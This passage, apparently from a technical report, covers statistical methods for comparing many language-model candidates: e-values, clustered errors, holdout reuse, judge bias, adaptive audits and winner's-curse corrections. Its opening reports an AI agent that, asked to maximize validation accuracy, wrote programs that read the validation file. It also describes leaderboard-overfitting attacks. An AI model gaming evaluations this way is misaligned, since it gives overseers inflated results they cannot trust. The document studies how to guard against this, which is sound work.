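The agent must also be unable to read the test data. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the validation file was and instructed it to maximize validation accuracy using any data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the file, but none could when Sargsyan ran the same programs in a sandbox without the file. The sandbox is a separate component that the main software doesn't yet use, and it can't stop an agent from choosing a weak baseline that makes any change look like an improvement.

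Sargsyan tests each hypothesis on a separate part of the validation data to keep the tests independent. This requires a lot of data when there are hundreds of proposals. A benchmark the size of MMLU, split among 150 candidates, would give each one 94 questions, which is too few for the average paired test even without correcting for multiple testing. With the Bonferroni threshold, the benchmark would be enough for about 45 candidates.

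## Assumptions that fail in language-model evaluation

The betting test assumes that, when the null hypothesis is true, the candidate's expected advantage on the next observation, given the earlier results, never exceeds what the null allows. Language-model evaluations violate this assumption in several ways, and a larger sample often makes the result worse because the apparent evidence for a wrong answer grows.

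### Related items

An *evidence unit* is whatever the test counts as one fresh observation. Suppose a benchmark includes every prompt in five rewordings, and a candidate that wins on one rewording wins on all five. The candidate is no better than the reference, so it wins on 10% of prompts and loses on 10%. An evaluator who stakes half their fortune on each response multiplies it by $1.5^5 = 7.6$ on a winning prompt and by $0.5^5 = 0.03$ on a losing one. The expected factor per prompt is

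$$0.1 \times 7.59 + 0.1 \times 0.03 + 0.8 = 1.56$$

The evaluator therefore expects to make money even though the models are equally good. If the evaluator averages the five scores and bets once per prompt, the expected factor is 1 again.

Guo ran 20,000 simulated trials with no true gain. When observations in the same cluster had a correlation of 0.95 and the test treated each row as independent evidence, it crossed its threshold in 72.8% of trials. Treating each cluster as one unit of evidence cut this to 1.27%.

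Ordinary standard errors have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in ten languages. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

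| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to which questions are on the test and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. If pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the standard error is

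$$\sqrt{\frac{1/12 + (1/6)/10}{100}} = 3.2 \text{ points}$$

An evaluator who treated the 1,000 responses as independent would report 1.6 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for dependence within clusters by resampling whole clusters when it computes a confidence interval.

Clustered standard errors still rely on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Position* (2025) argues against this approximation for small evaluations. In its simulations, intervals based on the approximation failed on small clustered benchmarks, and a Bayesian model of the clusters did better.

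Grouping responses by prompt increases the number of responses needed even when they are independent. In the earlier paired test, confirming a ten-point gain took about 115 independent items. With ten responses per prompt and one bet on their average, it takes about 1,150 responses if the ten always agree. It still takes about 340 if they are independent, because the evaluator can't stake more than their whole fortune on any one bet. Taking one response to each of many different prompts is usually better.

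### Data that helped to choose the candidate

Under Guo's framework, data that shaped a candidate doesn't count as evidence for it. To test the effect of breaking this rule, Guo simulated 64 variants of a candidate, none of which met the required margin. The test always ran to a fixed number of observations, so early stopping could not affect the result. When the evaluator chose a variant using a separate small sample, the e-value reached 20 in 0.052% of 100,000 trials. When the evaluator chose the variant with the highest e-value and kept that e-value, the rate rose to 3.8%. When the evaluator chose the same way but then tested the variant on fresh data, the rate fell to 0.063%.

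All three rates are below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, but only because this test was very cautious. Most of the increase comes from choosing the best of 64 results. Guo gave each variant independent data, so this choice multiplies a small error rate by nearly 64. If each variant had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 96% of trials.

In a real search, the variants usually answer the same prompts, so their results are correlated and the multiplier may be smaller. But an agent that sees each score can use it to design the next variant, which Guo did not simulate. Fresh data solves the problem in both cases.

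### When the benchmark runs out

Whether a benchmark of only 200 prompts is large enough depends on whether the claim is about those prompts or the wider population they came from.

For a claim about the 200 prompts alone, the evaluator can sample without replacement, meaning that no prompt comes up twice. Suppose each model's result on each prompt is fixed, and the null hypothesis is that the candidate's average advantage over all $N$ prompts is $m$. If its scores on the first $t-1$ prompts add up to $S_{t-1}$, the average over the remaining prompts must be

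$$m_t = \frac{Nm - S_{t-1}}{N-t+1}$$

The evaluator bets against $m_t$, the mean that the null implies for the remaining prompts, instead of $m$. For example, suppose there are 200 prompts, the null is no advantage, and the candidate has ten more wins than losses after 100 prompts. If the null is true, the candidate must have ten more losses than wins on the other 100, so $m_t$ is −0.1 and even a tie counts as evidence for the candidate. The standard error also shrinks faster than usual. After 100 prompts it is about 0.71 times the ordinary one, and after all 200 it is zero.

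Most developers want to know how a candidate will perform on prompts that users have yet to write. For that purpose, the 200 prompts are an ordinary sample, and the null stays at $m$ throughout. A candidate with a ten-point advantage reaches an e-value of about 187 by the last prompt if its evidence grows at the average rate. That is enough for a single test but far below the threshold of 3,000 for a pool of 150 candidates.

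An evaluator who reran the same prompts and got the same results would square the e-value. An e-value of 5 would become 25 and pass the threshold with no new information. Sampling the prompts at random with replacement causes the same problem more gradually. If an ineffective candidate wins on 10% of prompts and loses on another 10%, it has a 47% chance of being ahead on a random set of 200. With sensible bets and unlimited draws from those 200, the test would eventually confirm that lead, even though it doesn't exist in the population. Guo's searches over handwritten-digit classifiers drew up to 800 samples with replacement from pools of 270 images, so Guo limits the guarantee to those pools.

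### Limiting what each test reveals

When new prompts are expensive, the developer can reuse old ones safely if the agent learns very little about them from each test.

Exact scores can reveal enough about a test's answers to let a participant inflate later scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which the participant submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 150 random submissions and 200 questions, the combined answers would score about 69% on those questions and 50% on any others. The excess over 50% grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ questions.

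*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how restricting the feedback prevents this. If the agent has seen at most $k$ bits of output, it has at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each leads to one next step. The developer can therefore treat the search as a fixed list of $2^k$ possibilities and correct for all of them.

The correction is sometimes practical. Suppose an agent submits up to 150 candidates, learns only whether each one passed, and stops after five passes. Depending on those results, it could submit any of about 612 million different candidates. Dividing a 5% error probability among them raises the threshold for e-values to $1.2 \times 10^{10}$. The paired test then takes about 890 items on average, and roughly 1,200 for a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point gain. A single set of 1,200 prompts would therefore be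 enough for the whole search, provided the agent sees only the pass/fail results. Testing every candidate on new prompts would require allowing about 510 prompts for each. Reusing prompts reduces the number that must be written but not the amount of grading, since ineffective candidates now run through 1,200 prompts instead of 510.

Dwork and colleagues also propose *Thresholdout*, which gives the agent numerical feedback. The agent can study a training set freely, while the developer keeps a holdout set. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, the agent learns only that they are close. If they differ, the agent has probably overfitted to the training set, and it receives a score with random noise added. The noise is calibrated to limit the influence of any single holdout item on the answers, a property called differential privacy.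 The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. These growth rates omit constants, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many queries a holdout set of 200 prompts can support.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, suits a search that needs only the best score so far. It works as follows:

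1. Compute the new submission's score but don't release it.
2. If the score beats the best released score by more than a step $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and release it.
3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times. This limits the number of possible histories, as in the pass/fail example. Blum and Hardt prove that after $t$ submissions, the released score is more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ away from the true score of the best submission with probability at most

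$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\ln\frac{4t}{\eta}+1\right)$$

With 200 prompts and 150 submissions, the guarantee allows an error of 58 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of $\eta$. Reducing this bound to five points would take about 300,000 prompts. The guarantee is useful mainly because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root.

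In practice the method does much better than the bound. Blum and Hardt also give a version with no step size to choose, which releases a score only if it beats the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference. They tested it on 4,000 labels against a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder. The released scores had only a small bias, while the exact scores that the competition site Kaggle released became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder changed the ranking very little, though there had been little overfitting to prevent. An ineffective change still passes the one-standard-error threshold about 16% of the time, so the Ladder protects the displayed score but does not replace a test for deciding whether to adopt a change.

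Small samples remain vulnerable to overfitting under the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack that builds up a submission step by step and can make the overfitting severe. The paper's variant of the Ladder, LadderBoot, releases an estimate from a random resample of the data instead of the actual score. Parallel agents add to the risk. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a bound in which the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents with separate leaderboards may therefore need five times as many prompts. A developer can avoid this by giving all the agents one shared best score.

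*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested how much research agents based on Claude overfit on eight datasets when nobody tries to attack the benchmark. It compressed an agent's training strategy into a short description and had the model rebuilt from it. A strategy that survives this compression can't depend on many details of the validation set, so it has limited scope to overfit. The same agents did overfit when the researchers steered them towards it by giving them access to the validation data. Ordinary searches may therefore be much safer than the worst case, but this result depends on keeping the validation data away from the agent.

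### One method, many trained models

A number called the seed controls the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Training with the same method but two different seeds produces two models with different true pass rates. A method therefore defines a distribution over trained models, and its score is the average true pass rate over that distribution.

Suppose a developer trains $m$ models with one method and tests each on $n$ separate items. Splitting the variance as Miller does, but with seeds in place of questions, gives

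$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{mn}$$

Adding items reduces only the second term. If the seed standard deviation is 3 points and the average pass rate is 75%, the standard errors are as follows.

| Trained models | Items per model | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.03 points |
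| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

With one trained model, adding more items cannot bring the error below 3 points. In the running example, a developer who trained one model per intervention and measured each perfectly would still pick the wrong intervention about 25% of the time. Successive elimination's bound of at most a 5% error probability would hold for choosing among the 16 trained models, but not among the 16 interventions.

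This matters only if the developer intends to use the method again, for instance on a larger model. A developer who will deploy the model they tested can treat that model as the candidate, and a lucky seed is a real advantage in that case.

Training more models costs money, so the number of items per model depends on the relative prices. If training one model costs as much as grading $c$ responses, the smallest error for a given budget comes from

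$$n = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}\sqrt{c}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is 43 points. If training a model costs as much as 100 graded responses, the developer should test each model on about 144 items and spend the rest of the budget on training more models. If training a model costs as much as 1,000 graded responses, the developer should test each one on about 460 items.

A sequential test of a method has to treat each trained model as one unit of evidence, so the simple betting test needs many models. A difference between two models' pass rates could in principle be as low as −1, so the evaluator can stake at most their whole fortune, and a gain of ten points multiplies that fortune by at most 1.1. Growing it to 20 times its starting value takes 32 trained models. A developer willing to assume that model scores are roughly normally distributed could usually confirm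 the same gain with an ordinary *t*-test on about five pairs, each consisting of a treated and a reference model trained from scratch, but would have to fix the number of pairs in advance.

### Judges that are biased or change

Most large evaluations use a language model as the judge. If its mistakes affect all candidates equally, comparisons remain fair, though they take more samples. Mistakes that favour one candidate are much more harmful. Suppose a reference model and a candidate both give unsafe responses 35% of the time. The judge marks 10% of the reference model's unsafe responses as safe, but 30% of the candidate's, because the candidate words them more politely. The candidate then appears seven percentage points safer, and an e-process will confirm the false gain if it runs long enough.

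A judge can also change during a run, such as when its provider updates the model. If it starts scoring responses five points higher halfway through, every candidate tested afterwards has a five-point advantage over those tested before. Elimination makes this harder to notice, since the rejected candidates have scores only from before the change. The evaluator can reduce the risk by fixing the judge's version and grading both models' responses to each prompt at the same time, so that a change affects both. They can also re-grade a stored set of responses at intervals to detect changes. If an update would reverse 5% of a consistent judge's verdicts, re-grading 100 responses reveals at least one reversal 99.4% of the time.

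Correcting a systematic bias takes human labels. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, propose ANCHOR, a method for placing a new model in a human ranking when only judge models have compared it with others. ANCHOR models the probability that a judge prefers model $i$'s response to model $j$'s as

$$\sigma\bigl(c\,(\theta_i-\theta_j) + h(x_i,x_j)\bigr)$$

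where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_i$ is model $i$'s score with human raters, $c$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in that score, and $h$ is its bias towards features $x$ of the responses, such as length or formatting. Past comparisons by humans and judges supply estimates of $c$ and $h$.

Zhou and colleagues prove that more judge comparisons can't remove the uncertainty in the human scale, which depends on the number of human comparisons. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, ANCHOR estimated scores more accurately than the competing methods. ANCHOR assumes that the judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones, so the correction would be invalid under drift, or under an intervention that makes the judge favor a response because of a feature missing from $x$.

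Could human labels be phased out once the judge has proved accurate? Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove that they can't without a loss of precision. Their method, PP-Rank, averages the judge's predictions over many prompts and corrects the result with human ratings from a random sample. For a pass rate over $T$ responses, the same idea gives

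$$\hat p = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t + \frac{H_t}{\pi_t}(Y_t - f_t)\right]$$

where $f_t$ is the judge's score, $\pi_t$ is the probability that a human also grades the response, $H_t$ is 1 if one does and 0 otherwise, and $Y_t$ is the human's score. Dividing by $\pi_t$ keeps the correction right on average, as it does in CELEUS.

Suppose the true pass rate is 75%, the judge agrees with humans on 90% of responses, and humans grade a random tenth of 10,000 responses. Combining the judge's grades with the human grades gives a standard error of 1.04 points, compared with 1.37 for the 1,000 human grades alone. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 1,700 human grades. PP-Rank also adjusts the weight on the judge's predictions according to their accuracy, so in large samples its estimate is never less precise than one from human ratings alone.

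The proof that human sampling must continue concerns a pair of models between which human preferences are partly random. If the chance of collecting a human rating for that pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of the win rate can have an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, even with a fixed judge. The judge can't supply the missing information, so precision depends on the number of human ratings.

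Suppose the true win rate is 50% and the evaluator asks for a rating in round $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$. After 10,000 rounds, they have about 200 ratings and a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. After a million rounds, they have about 2,000 ratings and a standard error of 1.1 points. If they instead ask for ratings in a constant 5% of rounds, the standard error is 2.2 points after 10,000 rounds and 0.2 after a million.

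The result does not rule out estimates that improve more slowly. It also does not apply to a judge that predicts every human rating perfectly, which would make human ratings unnecessary. Sargent and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because people's preferences vary too much for any judge to predict each one. A good judge can still reduce how often the evaluator must sample expensive comparisons. In their synthetic experiments, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision.

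PP-Rank's guarantees are large-sample results for an evaluation time fixed in advance, so they don't cover stopping as soon as the ranking looks clear. They also require every pair of models to keep a minimum chance of selection, so no candidate can be dropped altogether.

### Choosing items adaptively

An evaluator who uses earlier results to choose the next prompt can still estimate a model's average score under three conditions. Hsu and Shekhar require that the selection probabilities depend only on past results, that every prompt have some chance of selection, and that the estimate weight each result by the inverse of its selection probability. An expert who looks for weak spots by intuition can't meet the last condition, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each prompt.

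Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, deal with such searches by testing a different null hypothesis, that the model has no *failure mode*. A failure mode is a group of prompts that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the population and has an average score below a limit $q$. Under this null, every group the auditor could choose has an average of at least $q$, so the bet is fair or unfavourable whichever group they pick, and the test stays valid without selection probabilities. The auditor must draw a random prompt from the chosen group. A single hand-picked prompt is not evidence against this null, because even a model that meets the limit on every large group will fail on some prompts.

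Suppose the limit is 90% safe responses and an auditor bets that the chosen group's rate is 70%. Each unsafe response multiplies the evidence by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and each safe one multiplies it by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. If the group's true rate is 70%, the evidence reaches 20 after about 20 responses on average.

An auditor who spends the first 50 responses on groups without problems will have lost nearly all of their stake by the time they find a group with problems. Zhou and colleagues' best-performing test avoids this by dividing the initial stake among all possible starting times, so that some of it remains when the auditor finds such a group. The test also updates the failure rate it bets on as results arrive.

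Failing to find a problem doesn't prove that there is none. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will have reached a failure mode by the $m$-th observation and will stay on it. Rejecting this null means the model passes the audit. Although an audit can fail a model early, they prove that any valid test with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that deserves to pass before observation $m$, because an adaptive auditor might still find a failure later.

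How much a passed audit tells us about a model depends on how well the auditor searched for failures. In simulations on GPQA science questions, Zhou and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy in chemistry. Auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the problem and passed the model, while an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 observations to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole model only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the sampling strategy is certain to eventually find any failure mode.

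Another audit covered a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output agreed with human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a limit of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each query's category.

Responses from an adaptive audit can't also be used to rank candidates. The auditor gives each model the prompts that model seems to handle worst, so two models' average scores come from different, deliberately difficult sets of prompts. A developer could choose finalists using a common random sample and then audit each one separately, dividing the allowed error probability among the finalists if a joint guarantee is needed.

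## Estimating the winner's true score

A developer who has picked a finalist usually wants to report how safe it is. Even if the choice was right, the finalist's score in the comparison is, on average, higher than its true score.

### How far the top score overshoots

Suppose 150 interventions all leave the pass rate at 65%, and the developer scores each of them on its own 200 items. Each score then has a standard error of 3.37 points. On a normal approximation, the top score exceeds 65% by 3.37 points times the largest of 150 standard normal variables. The largest of $K$ such variables is below $z$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$. Differentiating gives its density, so its expected value is

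$$\kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. For $K = 150$ this is 2.65. The top score is therefore about 73.9% on average, or 8.9 points too high.

A simple bound shows how the overshoot grows. For any $\lambda > 0$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the largest variable is at most the sum of the exponentials for all $K$, so

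$$e^{\lambda\kappa_K} \le E\left[e^{\lambda \max_k Z_k}\right] \le K e^{\lambda^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives $\kappa_K \le \sqrt{2\ln K}$. The bound is loose here (3.17 instead of 2.65), but it shows that the overshoot grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 6.0 points for 16 candidates to 11.3 for 1,500.

Sharing items reduces the overshoot. If all the candidates answer the same 200 items, an easy set raises every score without favoring any one candidate, so only the noise that differs between candidates contributes to the overshoot. If any two candidates get different results on a share $d$ of the $n$ items, that noise has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$. The overshoot is then 5.9 points when $d$ is 20% and 4.2 points when it is 10%. An unusually easy or hard set of items still shifts all the scores together, including the winner's,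 with a standard error of 2.5 points when $d$ is 20%.

These figures assume that all the candidates are equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that differ. If true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the noise that differs between candidates has standard error $e$, then measured scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. On average, a fraction $h^2 = s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of a candidate's measured lead over the pool average is real. The top candidate's measured lead averages $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, so the expected overstatement is

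$$(1-h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = \frac{\kappa_K\,e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

If the true rates of the 150 candidates had a standard deviation of five points, the winner of the 200-item comparison would score about 16 points above the average, but its true rate would be about 11 points above it.

### Bias from dropping and stopping

Procedures that drop weak candidates early also bias the losers' scores downward. In the first round of sequential halving in the running example, eight of the twelve ineffective candidates are normally dropped, with scores that are 2.4 points too low on average. They get no more samples, so this error remains. The four that stay have scores 4.9 points too high on average, but another 200 samples each reduce that error to 1.6 points. The average bias over all twelve is therefore −1.1 points.

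Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, for many sampling procedures, every candidate's average score after a fixed number of rounds is biased downward or unbiased. The procedure must meet two conditions. A higher average for a candidate must never make the procedure less likely to sample that candidate, and when the procedure samples a different one, the first candidate's results must not affect which one it picks. lil' UCB meets both conditions, as does a greedy rule that always samples the current leader.

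That theorem doesn't cover the score of a winner chosen at a time that depends on the data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate the effects of sampling, stopping and choosing. For one fixed candidate with $N$ samples and an average score $\hat p$, they show that

$$E[\hat p] - p = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat p, N)}{E[N]}$$

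The proof uses the total score, $\hat p N$. Each sample adds $p$ on average, and the procedure determines whether to take it before its result is known, so $E[\hat p N] = p\,E[N]$. Subtracting $E[\hat p]\,E[N]$ from both sides gives the formula. The bias is negative when higher scores are correlated with more samples, as in halving.

Stopping when results look good has the opposite effect, because runs with high scores then end with fewer samples. An evaluator who stops at the first safe response from a 65% model will on average report a pass rate of 80%. Betting tests have a milder version of the problem. In the earlier paired test with a true gain of ten points, a classical formula cited by Shin and colleagues implies that the observed gain averages about 13 points when the evidence reaches 20. The test's false-alarm guarantee still holds, but reporting a gain of 13 points would overstate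 the improvement.

Choosing the highest scorer also pushes the bias upwards, so the net bias of a winner's score could be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues prove that it is always positive for lil' UCB, because raising one of the winner's scores never makes the procedure choose a different candidate or take more samples of the winner before choosing it. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the gaps were larger, because the test ended sooner. They left open whether Track-and-Stop and similar methods also overstate the winner's score.

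### Correcting the winner's score

Suppose the top candidate in the 150-candidate case scores 74% and the runner-up scores 73%. An ordinary 95% interval around the top score runs from 67.4% to 80.6%, which excludes the true rate of 65%.

The simplest fix is to test the finalist on new items. With 200 new items, the score is unbiased and has an ordinary confidence interval of ±6.6 points. This adds 200 responses to the 30,000 already used in the comparison. The score stays unbiased only if the developer reports it regardless of the result. If the developer tests several finalists this way and reports the best score, that score is again biased upward by selection.

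If no new items are available, the developer can hold back some of the original ones to estimate the winner's score. This leaves less data for choosing the winner. In simulations based on a job-training trial at 13 sites, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023, *Inference on Winners*) found that choosing a site with only half the data lowered the average true benefit of the chosen site by over a quarter. If new prompts are available, a model developer can avoid most of this loss by choosing with all the existing data and then collecting only the winner's responses to the new prompts.

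Another approach widens the intervals until all 150 contain their true scores at once with 95% probability, so the winner's interval is covered too. For independent normal scores, this takes ±3.58 standard errors (12.1 points) instead of ±1.96. Simultaneous confidence sequences also remain valid whenever sampling stops. Using Howard and colleagues' normal-mixture formula, tuned for 200 samples and with the error probability divided among the candidates, they extend 15.8 points either side. An evaluator who has run successive elimination already has such intervals, but they are still centred on the winner's inflated score.

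Andrews and colleagues instead ask what the winner's score says about its true rate, given that it won. If $x$ is the top score, $a$ the runner-up's and $\sigma$ the standard error, a candidate with true rate $\mu$ that scores at least $a$ will score at least $x$ with probability

$$\frac{1-\Phi\left((x-\mu)/\sigma\right)}{1-\Phi\left((a-\mu)/\sigma\right)}$$

Setting this to 1/2 and solving for $\mu$ gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Setting it to 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval. In the example, the estimate is 66.9%, much closer to the truth than 74%, but the interval runs from 31.8% to 79.5%. The interval extends so far down because a much weaker candidate that won would also have won narrowly.

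This *conditional* interval contains the true rate in 95% of the runs that any given candidate wins. That is a strict requirement, and such intervals have infinite average width. *Hybrid* intervals need only 95% coverage over all runs, regardless of who wins. To get one, the developer computes a simultaneous interval at the stricter 99.5% level, then repeats the conditional calculation assuming that the true rate lies inside it. In the example, the hybrid interval runs from 60.0% to 79.7%.

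A related test is easier to compute. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, when p-values are independent, a developer can accept the winner at the 5% level if its p-value is at most 5% of the second-smallest p-value. The test remains valid conditional on which candidate won and needs no correction for the size of the pool. With the runner-up at 73%, the winner would have to score about 76.2% to be accepted as better than 65%.

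*Shrinkage* multiplies each score's distance from the pool average by $h^2$. The developer can estimate $h^2$ by comparing the spread of the 150 scores with the spread that noise alone would produce. When all the candidates are equally good, the two spreads are nearly equal, so the estimated $h^2$ is close to zero and the estimate of the winner's true score is usually between 65% and 66%.

| Method | New responses | Estimate | 95% interval | Guarantee |
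|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 0 | 74% | 67.4–80.6% | None after selection |
| New items for the finalist | 200 | 65% on average | ±6.6 points | Holds for any finalist |
| Simultaneous intervals | 0 | 74% | 61.9–86.1% | Holds over all runs |
| Simultaneous confidence sequences | 0 | 74% | 58.2–89.8% | Also holds at any stopping time |
| Conditional inference | 0 | 66.9% | 31.8–79.5% | Holds for each possible winner |
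| Hybrid inference | 0 | 66.9% | 60.0–79.7% | Holds over all runs |
| Shrinkage | 0 | 65–66% | – | Depends on the assumed distribution |

Shrinkage looks best here because the example fits its assumptions. If 149 candidates had true scores of 65% and one had a true score of 80%, the spread in observed scores would barely exceed the noise, and shrinkage would cut an observed score of 80% to about 67%. Conditional inference would leave it at 79.8% if the runner-up scored 74%. Alignment interventions may well follow this pattern, with many having no effect and a few working. Andrews and colleagues found a similar problem in data on economic mobility in US neighbourhoods. Intervals that assumed normally distributed effects contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

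The corrections matter less when the winner is far ahead. In the job-training trial, one site in San Jose had raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person, but a replication at 12 other sites found a loss of $1,135. San Jose led the other original sites by so much that the conditional and hybrid corrections for selection changed its estimate by at most $3, so Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme really had worked less well elsewhere. In the neighbourhood data, where the winners had many close rivals, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide with the ordinary method, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional.

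A developer might also want to know how well a whole search procedure performs, rather than one winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. It freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two. It uses scores on one part to weight the candidates and the other part to measure their weighted average performance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples if the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking only the top scorer doesn't meet that condition. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 10.5% more weight. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so a developer who will deploy only the top scorer needs a different estimate.

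### What self-improvement loops report about themselves

An automated search makes many selections, usually on the same items. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each generation, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction by any amount. They also scored the loop's instructions on 600 held-out items to measure how much performance had really changed.

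Most loops used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, started from a one-sentence instruction and ran for 20 generations. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting banking queries into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

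When most proposals are harmful, adopted ones overstate their gains by more than the formula for the top score implies. Suppose a single rewrite is one standard error worse than the incumbent. The loop adopts it only if noise favors it by more than one standard error. In those cases the noise averages 1.53 standard errors, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard error for a harmful change.

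With this condition added, and with estimates of proposal quality from separate pilot runs, Hu and Tang's model predicted that first-generation adoptions on 16 items would overstate their gains by 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77, for instance, the model predicted 7.0 points, but the observed overstatement was 12.9.

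For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the runs began and ran each condition eight times. The table shows the results for loops that adopted any apparent improvement. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
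|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A larger selection set reduced score inflation in every setting, although the reduction on Banking77 was not quite statistically significant. The larger set clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC.

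### Lock-in and acceptance rules

Reusing the selection set also causes what Hu and Tang call *lock-in*, in which an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score. If that score is nine points too high, a rewrite that is five points better will appear four points worse, unless it is lucky on the same items. The loop may then keep a mediocre incumbent for many generations.

The results fit this account but don't prove it. With 16 items, the incumbent's excess over the starting instruction's own error rose from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. Adoptions that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicts for fresh items. Lock-in would produce this pattern because a lucky incumbent makes each new gain look smaller. It's less clear that lock-in did much harm. In runs where the researchers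 scored every candidate on the held-out items, 14% of late proposals appeared better than the incumbent, but by less than 1.8 points, which is within the measurement error.

Lock-in may protect a loop from harmful changes. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new selection items every generation. Over three runs, the loops adopted 33 changes instead of 16, and the average real gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that when most proposals are harmful, fresh items alone don't fix a rule that accepts any apparent gain.

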